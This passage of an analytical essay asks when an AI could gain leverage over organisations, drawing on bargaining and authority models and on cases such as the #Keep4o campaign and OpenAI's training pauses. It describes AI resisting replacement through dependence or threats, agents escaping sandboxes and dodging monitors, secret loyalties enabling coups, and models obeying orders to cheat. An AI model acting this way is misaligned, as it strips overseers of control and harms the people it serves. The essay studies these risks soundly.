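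On 31 October 2024, thousands of people lined O'Connell Street in Dublin to see a parade that a website had listed. The police announced that there was no parade and asked everyone to leave, according to Irish America's *Website owner behind non-existent Dublin Halloween parade* (2024). Yudkowsky and Soares write that a language model caused this "without even trying", but the evidence for that is poor. In The Irish Post's *Website owner behind non-existent Dublin Halloween parade*, the owner says AI did 10 or 20 per cent of the work and blames a human writer's mistake. Despite its title, TweakTown's *AI fools thousands of people* (2024) reports that a member of staff pasted the previous year's notice into the 2024 calendar. The owner had a reason to play down his use of AI, but a copied notice explains the mistake well enough without it.

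The crowd in Dublin was more than a hundred times larger than either of the AI Village's, but AI had much less to do with it. People came because they expected a real theatre company to put on a free Halloween show, and because others shared the listing on social media. An AI could have posted the same notice, but the people who came would have been there to watch a parade and would have gone home when the police told them to.

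### The users who wanted their chatbot back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes people who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support, and some who treated it as a romantic partner. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and gave paying subscribers access again.

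This case comes closest to an AI changing what a large organisation does. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o asked for the campaign or planned it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that makes the case more worrying, since a smarter AI could set out to win supporters. OpenAI (2026) gave a more ordinary explanation, that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation. The supporters were also customers, and keeping an old model available for them was a small concession.

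The concession lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. The campaigners organised again, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

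The protesters could complain and cancel their subscriptions, but they could not run the model themselves because OpenAI had never released it for download. Even one loyal engineer with access to OpenAI's servers might have helped GPT-4o more than all the protesters did. An AI trying to stay in use would need supporters in the right jobs, and those people would have far more to lose than a subscriber who protests online.

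### Passing as someone else

The largest sum in any of these cases went to human criminals. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent them about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues.

He had reportedly been suspicious of the message that invited him, but the familiar faces reassured him. In terms of the clerk's decision, the call raised $p$ above 99%. He thought he was doing what his employer wanted, so the criminals did not have to persuade him to betray it. Like Wilhelm Voigt in his captain's uniform, they used the authority of a real position.

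Fraud of this kind is common and often needs no video. The FBI received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses in 2024 from schemes in which criminals used compromised or imitated business email accounts to redirect payments. These losses show that a sender with no authority can get large sums out of organisations. A capable AI could presumably run such a fraud without human partners, though it would have difficulty finding accounts to receive the money. But the thief who took $25 million from Arup gained no further influence over it, because a firm that discovers a theft calls the police and changes its procedures.

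### Gains that nobody fought over

The people in these cases gave an AI things they could easily spare or that a sponsor had paid for. Almost nobody was trying hard to stop it. When people did push back, even for fun, the AI usually lost. Claudius gave away its stock to journalists, and GPT-4o's supporters lost once OpenAI had made its decision.

These cases don't show that AI systems will always lose. Luna and Claudius were trying to sell books and snacks, they ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and nobody had trained them to resist manipulation. The record would also omit any AI that had secretly obtained something important, just as court files omit contract killers who were never caught.

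A better test would give an AI a modest goal, such as getting a town council to change a parking rule, but no lease, budget or helpful sponsor. The researchers would tell the council's staff that an AI was trying to influence them, and would pay a competent team to stop it.

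## When would messages and money give an AI strategic leverage?

Premise 4, that an AI could use words and money well enough to prevail over people who oppose it, depends a great deal on what those people would lose by cutting it off. For example, a town council that doesn't want to change its parking rules can ignore an AI's emails about them for years. Ignoring the AI would be more awkward if it also ran the town's benefit payments and nobody on the staff remembered how to make them without it.

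### Power as other people's dependence

It means little to say that someone "has power" without saying over whom, as the sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, pointed out. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and proposed that it equals B's dependence on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B depends more on A the more B wants something that A can grant or withhold, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. A man who wants to build a house depends heavily on a lender if no other lender will lend to him.

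The rule works in both directions. The council depends on the AI for its payments, but the AI depends on whoever supplies its computers and electricity, unless it has copies running elsewhere. Emerson argued that equal dependence doesn't cancel out power, because each side can still get a lot from the other.

A simple bargaining model shows how much difference the alternatives make. Suppose that the council and the AI can produce 100 units of value a year together, and that without a deal the council could secure $d$ and the AI nothing. Under a standard rule from bargaining theory, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, each side gets what it would have had alone plus half of whatever is left. The AI therefore gains

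$$\frac{100-d}{2}.$$

If the council could secure 90 by itself, the AI gains 5. If the council's clerks have left and it could secure only 20 by itself, the AI gains 40. The AI might ask for control over the parking rules instead of money.

These figures apply only if the council's sole alternative is to do without AI. If it could install a rival model, or have this one retrained to stop making demands, at a cost of 4, its alternative would be worth 96 and the AI would gain only 2, even if the council would be helpless without any AI. Retraining has no equivalent with human staff, since an employer can dismiss an accountant who refuses to work but can't alter her so that she stops wanting a pay rise.

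The AI does better if replacing it takes time. If the switch took three months, the council might produce value at a rate of only 20 a year during that period. Ignoring the cost of the switch, the council's alternative for that year would then be worth $0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 100 = 80$, and the AI would gain 10. The AI would also do better if every rival model made the same demands, or if retraining only taught it to hide its aims until the council stopped checking.

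The terms also depend on what each side stands to lose. If the council could secure 20 alone and the AI regards being switched off as a loss of 60, the AI settles for 10 instead of 40. If the AI has nothing to lose but could damage the council's records badly enough to leave the council at −60 for the year, the AI gains 80. An AI that can break into computers could therefore gain more by threatening harm than by refusing to help.

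At present, most of this bargaining power belongs to companies. If the developer can retrain the AI whenever it likes, the council depends on the developer rather than on the AI, and the developer can raise its prices. The AI has bargaining power of its own only to the extent that the developer can't control it.

Emerson listed four ways to make an unequal relationship more equal. The weaker side can care less about what the stronger side provides, or find another source. It can also give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, for example by offering it status, or cut off the stronger side's other options. Emerson linked the last of these to coalitions. A hundred towns that dealt with the AI only as a group would be in a better position than one town alone.

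He also described how people may change their values until giving in hurts less, which can look like a solution but leaves the power unchanged. For example, councillors who have followed the AI's advice on parking for ten years may come to think that parking was never their business. They would stop feeling pushed, but the AI could push them just as hard on the next matter.

### Who decides when the boss is busy

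An adviser can gain control without refusing anything. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled how someone with the right to decide can lose actual control of the decision to a subordinate.

In their model, a principal can choose one of several projects, which all look alike at first. She learns what they are worth with probability $E$, and her adviser learns it with probability $e$. If she is informed, she picks her favourite whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because picking at random could be disastrous. If neither of them knows anything, they do nothing. The adviser therefore effectively decides with probability

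$$(1-E)\,e.$$

If the principal is informed in 20% of cases and an AI adviser in 90%, the AI decides in $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of them. If she gets busier and the AI gets better, and the figures become 5% and 99%, the AI decides in about 94%, even though she still has the right to overrule it every time.

She may also welcome the change. Suppose that her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the AI's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. Her expected gain rises from $0.2 \times 100 + 0.72 \times 80 = 77.6$ to about 80.2, not counting the time she saves. If the AI's favourite were worth only 50 to her, her expected gain would fall from 56 to 52, but she might still accept that loss in exchange for a free afternoon. People could hand over most of their decisions this way without anyone making an obvious mistake.

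The calculation treats $E$ and $e$ as fixed, but in the full model both parties choose how hard to look. The principal looks less hard when the adviser is more thorough and when she trusts his aims more. The adviser looks less hard if he expects her to overrule him, which gives human bosses a reason to interfere less. An AI might not need this encouragement. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, and when several superiors share control. A manager supervising hundreds of copies of an AI would be overloaded and face urgent decisions most days.

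The model also assumes that information is all or nothing, and that approving the adviser's favourite is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that the principal's formal authority matters more without the second assumption. If one of the serious projects would lose her money and the adviser can show her verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules that project out.

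That assumption is doubtful for an AI with hostile aims. Suppose she gains 80 from 99 out of 100 of its proposals and loses 10,000 from the remaining one. On average she loses about 21 per proposal, so she would do better to reject them all. But after 50 good proposals in a row, she would probably be approving them faster than before.

Strategic leverage means being able to change what an organisation does while it is trying to prevent the change. An adviser who decides 94% of cases may still lack it, because a principal who becomes suspicious can put in more effort and raise $E$, provided she still has staff who know how to investigate. An AI could use its real authority to remove those staff, for instance by recommending that she cut the audit department.

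### What opponents can do

People who want to stop an AI have several options, most of which require somebody outside the dispute to cooperate.

| Countermove | Who has to act | What the AI loses | What might keep it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze its accounts | Banks and exchanges | The means to pay people | Coins that no company can freeze, or money held by a human ally |
| Cut its access | The developer, or firms that provide servers and networks | Its contact with people and machines | Copies on other servers |
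| Refuse its instructions | Employees, officials and customers | The physical work they did for it | Other people, or machines, that carry on |
| Switch it off | Whoever runs the computers | Everything that copy was doing | Copies elsewhere, or users who can't do without it |

An AI can be switched off, which is a serious weakness that a human opponent on the run from the police doesn't have. It can reduce this weakness by spreading to more computers, as Karnofsky's huge workforce of copies might, but someone still owns each computer and pays for its electricity.

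The last entry in the table doesn't require the AI to hide or fight. If switching off the AI would endanger a hospital's patients, the doctors may object even if they dislike the AI. An AI gains strategic leverage when a state or large organisation would lose more from every effective countermove than from giving in. Giving in once may look like the smaller loss, but it can invite further demands, so a government may reasonably accept a larger loss to avoid setting a precedent, as Costa Rica did when it refused to pay the Conti gang.

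Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement that fits this problem, in which an adviser can start projects without asking and the principal can stop them afterwards, but only with difficulty. She steps in only when stopping a project is worth the trouble. Impeaching a president is one of their examples. The harder it is to intervene, the more the adviser can do without being stopped.

### OpenAI's pauses

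OpenAI has provided the best recent evidence that a developer will use countermoves against its own systems. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of its training runs got around a block on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of those models with tools, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

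The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* apparently counts the 11 days from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The wider pause became public only on the 25th. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting flaws that OpenAI says it has since fixed. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet without its monitors noticing.

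The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October.

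The episode is good evidence that a developer can halt its most advanced work at short notice and keep it halted for days, but weaker evidence that it can react quickly. In August, OpenAI had announced that it expected staff to pause an activity if they received a highest-priority alert and couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September, staff took two and a half hours to pause the work, long enough for an agent with access to a bank account to make a lot of payments. If the September alert was also highest-priority, they took about five times as long as expected.

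The agent was also trying to answer a search question and had no plan to keep itself running. Nobody outside OpenAI had a strong reason to want the run to continue.

### What a pause costs

OpenAI had already paused some work after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that meeting the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored.

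Competition adds to the cost of pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delay could have been expensive for a company that paused alone.

But the pauses mostly didn't affect customers. Work on customer-facing products continued during the pause after the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI described what it restarted in October, it mentioned training and internal use of its models. So neither pause tested what would happen if a developer had to withdraw a service that hospitals or banks relied on.

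Suppose a country's pension agency uses an AI that might be about to do £1 billion of damage, and investigating would mean suspending it for 11 days. If clerks can take over with some overtime, at £2 million a day, the suspension costs £22 million and is worthwhile if there is more than a 2.2% chance that the danger is real. If the clerks left years ago and each day costs £40 million in missed payments and emergency loans, the suspension costs £440 million, and the chance has to be above 44%. A warning that would have justified suspending the AI in its first year might therefore not be enough ten years in, once the clerks have gone.

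The agency could keep the cost down by paying clerks to practise, or by keeping a second system from a different supplier ready to take over. In the bargaining model, the council gets 95 if it can secure 90 alone and 60 if it can secure only 20, so it should be willing to pay up to 35 to maintain its alternative. But the alternative looks wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong, and private firms that pay for one may lose business to rivals that don't.

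### Replacing the people who could refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to help them. This is reassuring for anyone worried about an AI that can only send messages, but there is a strong argument that rulers will not always need people who can refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe in *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of their 2025 report, that even dictators rely on other people, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could let a leader replace those people with systems loyal only to him. Drones and robots could replace soldiers, and software could replace the civil servants who now see what the government is doing. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' work.

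A leader would need to replace only part of the force with machines. In the officers' game described earlier, each officer obeys if he expects more than 40% of the others to obey. If machines that always obey make up half the force, every human officer expects at least half the others to obey, so he obeys too, even if all his human colleagues would prefer to refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might have his AI workforce build the next generation of systems to secretly serve him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to the ones an army buys. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide an aim until they get a chance to act on it. Davidson and his co-authors add that a coup may need only part of the armed forces, since a few battalions have been enough in the past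 if they could keep the others from intervening.

These scenarios are about people who use AI to seize power, and the machines in them have bodies. They describe a world in which a digital-only AI would no longer need to command an army of humans, though they don't show that it could. An order to a drone is a message, and the drone checks only that the message carries the correct codes, not that the sender has a right to command it. The report considers the possibility that someone could use AI to hack into and take control of a state's military robots. An AI acting for itself might do the same.

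A dictator who replaced his guards with software would instead depend on whoever could change or disable it, and by Emerson's rule, those people would have power over him. The summary recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that AI developers audit their models for secret loyalties.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. If AI gradually supplied the work and the revenue, this incentive would weaken, even if nobody planned a coup and no AI disobeyed. In the bargaining model, this would be like raising the value of the government's alternative to its citizens' cooperation from 20 to 90.

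However, people can be protected even when their work isn't needed. Many countries pay pensions to people who will never work again. Pensioners can vote and have relatives who work, so they may be a poor guide to a society in which hardly anybody's labour is needed. Even so, laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, and we can't tell from Kulveit's argument for how long.

### Would the machines refuse?

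Replacing officials with AI would matter less if the AI turned down improper orders as often as people do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with private die rolls, as in Leib and Köbis's experiments on advice. People could earn a few cents more by lying about the rolls. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the rolls, and the researchers gave these instructions to human agents and to language models.

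When the instructions asked for honesty, humans and machines nearly always complied. When told to cheat on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents were much more likely to report honestly, even though the researchers paid them to follow the instructions. The models complied just as often when given instructions written for humans.

Warnings to the models helped to varying degrees. Explicitly forbidding them to misreport the rolls worked better than telling them that dishonesty violates principles of fairness. The ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's own instructions, where a corrupt official is unlikely to include it. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded to the warnings much better than the others.

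The way people gave their orders also mattered. In two earlier studies in the same paper, about 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose complete honesty. The dial let them get a dishonest result without asking for one. A minister who told an AI to "maximise public order" could avoid responsibility in much the same way.

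An AI that obeys an order to cheat for a few cents might still refuse an order to fire on a crowd. All four models also date from 2023 or 2024, and developers may since have trained their successors to refuse more. OpenAI's September agent, a far newer system, failed differently, by breaking a rule its developer wanted it to follow, even though its training already penalised such behaviour. An AI would have to be reliable both in refusing bad orders and in following legitimate rules, since a general could otherwise mistake a principled refusal for a malfunction, or the reverse.

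### The sceptics

Some critics accept that AI will become very capable and still doubt that it could prevail over people who oppose it.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that AI won't take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess". They expect AI to do best at tasks with a short horizon and clear feedback, such as writing a piece of code. They think extra intelligence helps less with long-term strategy because the world is so unpredictable. People who use AI tools for the short tasks could then compete with an AI that makes long-term plans.

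This argument is a good answer to a mastermind who foresees every countermove. It works less well if people can't trust their tools or no longer understand what the tools produce. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the humans in Barak and Edelman's argument need to keep $E$ reasonably high. An AI can also gain leverage without a brilliant plan if people come to depend on it for ordinary reasons.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people can decide how much power to give even a very capable system. Important institutions adopt new technology slowly, and engineers already know many ways to limit a system they don't fully trust, such as audits, circuit breakers and restricting its access to what it needs. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading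 people to act against their own interests.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't refute that prediction, because people lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey. OpenAI's experience in September partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The company had monitors and an automatic stop, as they would advise, and it halted its work when something went wrong. But the automatic stop didn't work, and an agent had found a gap in the barrier before any human did. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on organisations continuing to pay for precautions when a competitor offers the same service without them.

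Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, made a more practical objection to Karnofsky in a comment under one of his articles on the newsletter. He assumed the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it would build an army. A large factory needs a permit in most rich countries, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would realise they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops might produce plenty of small arms, but not the heavy weapons needed to win a global war. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he couldn't.

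One reader replied that software already directs a lot of physical activity. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pack what the software assigns them, and could send out a rogue AI's parcels without knowing it. A map service could cause traffic jams or keep voters from reaching the polls. These are plausible ways to do harm, but it is hard to see how an AI could use them to control a government that had noticed what it was doing.

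Lee's objection is strongest against an AI that has to acquire force for itself, starting with money. It hardly applies to an AI that a government has already put in charge of its weapons, and he agrees that this could go badly. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. Here he is closer to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar than one might expect of a sceptic, although they are less confident that governments under pressure from rivals will keep AI out of these systems.

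### Would people lose what the AI gained?

Even if an AI acquired a lot of power, people might keep most of theirs. In the bargaining model, when the council's alternative is worth 20, the AI takes 40 and the council gets 60, three times what it would have had alone.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seize substantial power, and asks what would follow for humans. He distinguishes three kinds of loss.

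*Domination* means that an AI has illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Such power can be legitimate, and Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans as a species no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

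People can be dominated without becoming much worse off. A council that changes its parking rules because it fears for its benefit payments is dominated on that point, but its residents can live much as they did before. People in a comfortable society run entirely by AI might have good lives and no say in where their civilisation was going. Someone who worries only about poverty or danger might accept that arrangement, but anyone who cares about self-government would not.

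Bales concludes that AI power could lead to human disempowerment in several ways, but that the most radical kinds would require AI to become extremely powerful, which he considers speculative. An AI with strategic leverage over one ministry would have far less power than that. To disenfranchise humanity, it would need to win a great many disputes against governments that could learn from the first few.

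He also notes that some philosophers count the ability to control people as domination, whether or not anyone uses it. On that view, an AI that could stop a country's pensions at will would already dominate the country, even if it always paid them on time. A government might not find out whether its AI had this ability until it tried to replace the AI. It would be safer to test this by switching the AI off for a day while the government still had clerks who could make the payments.
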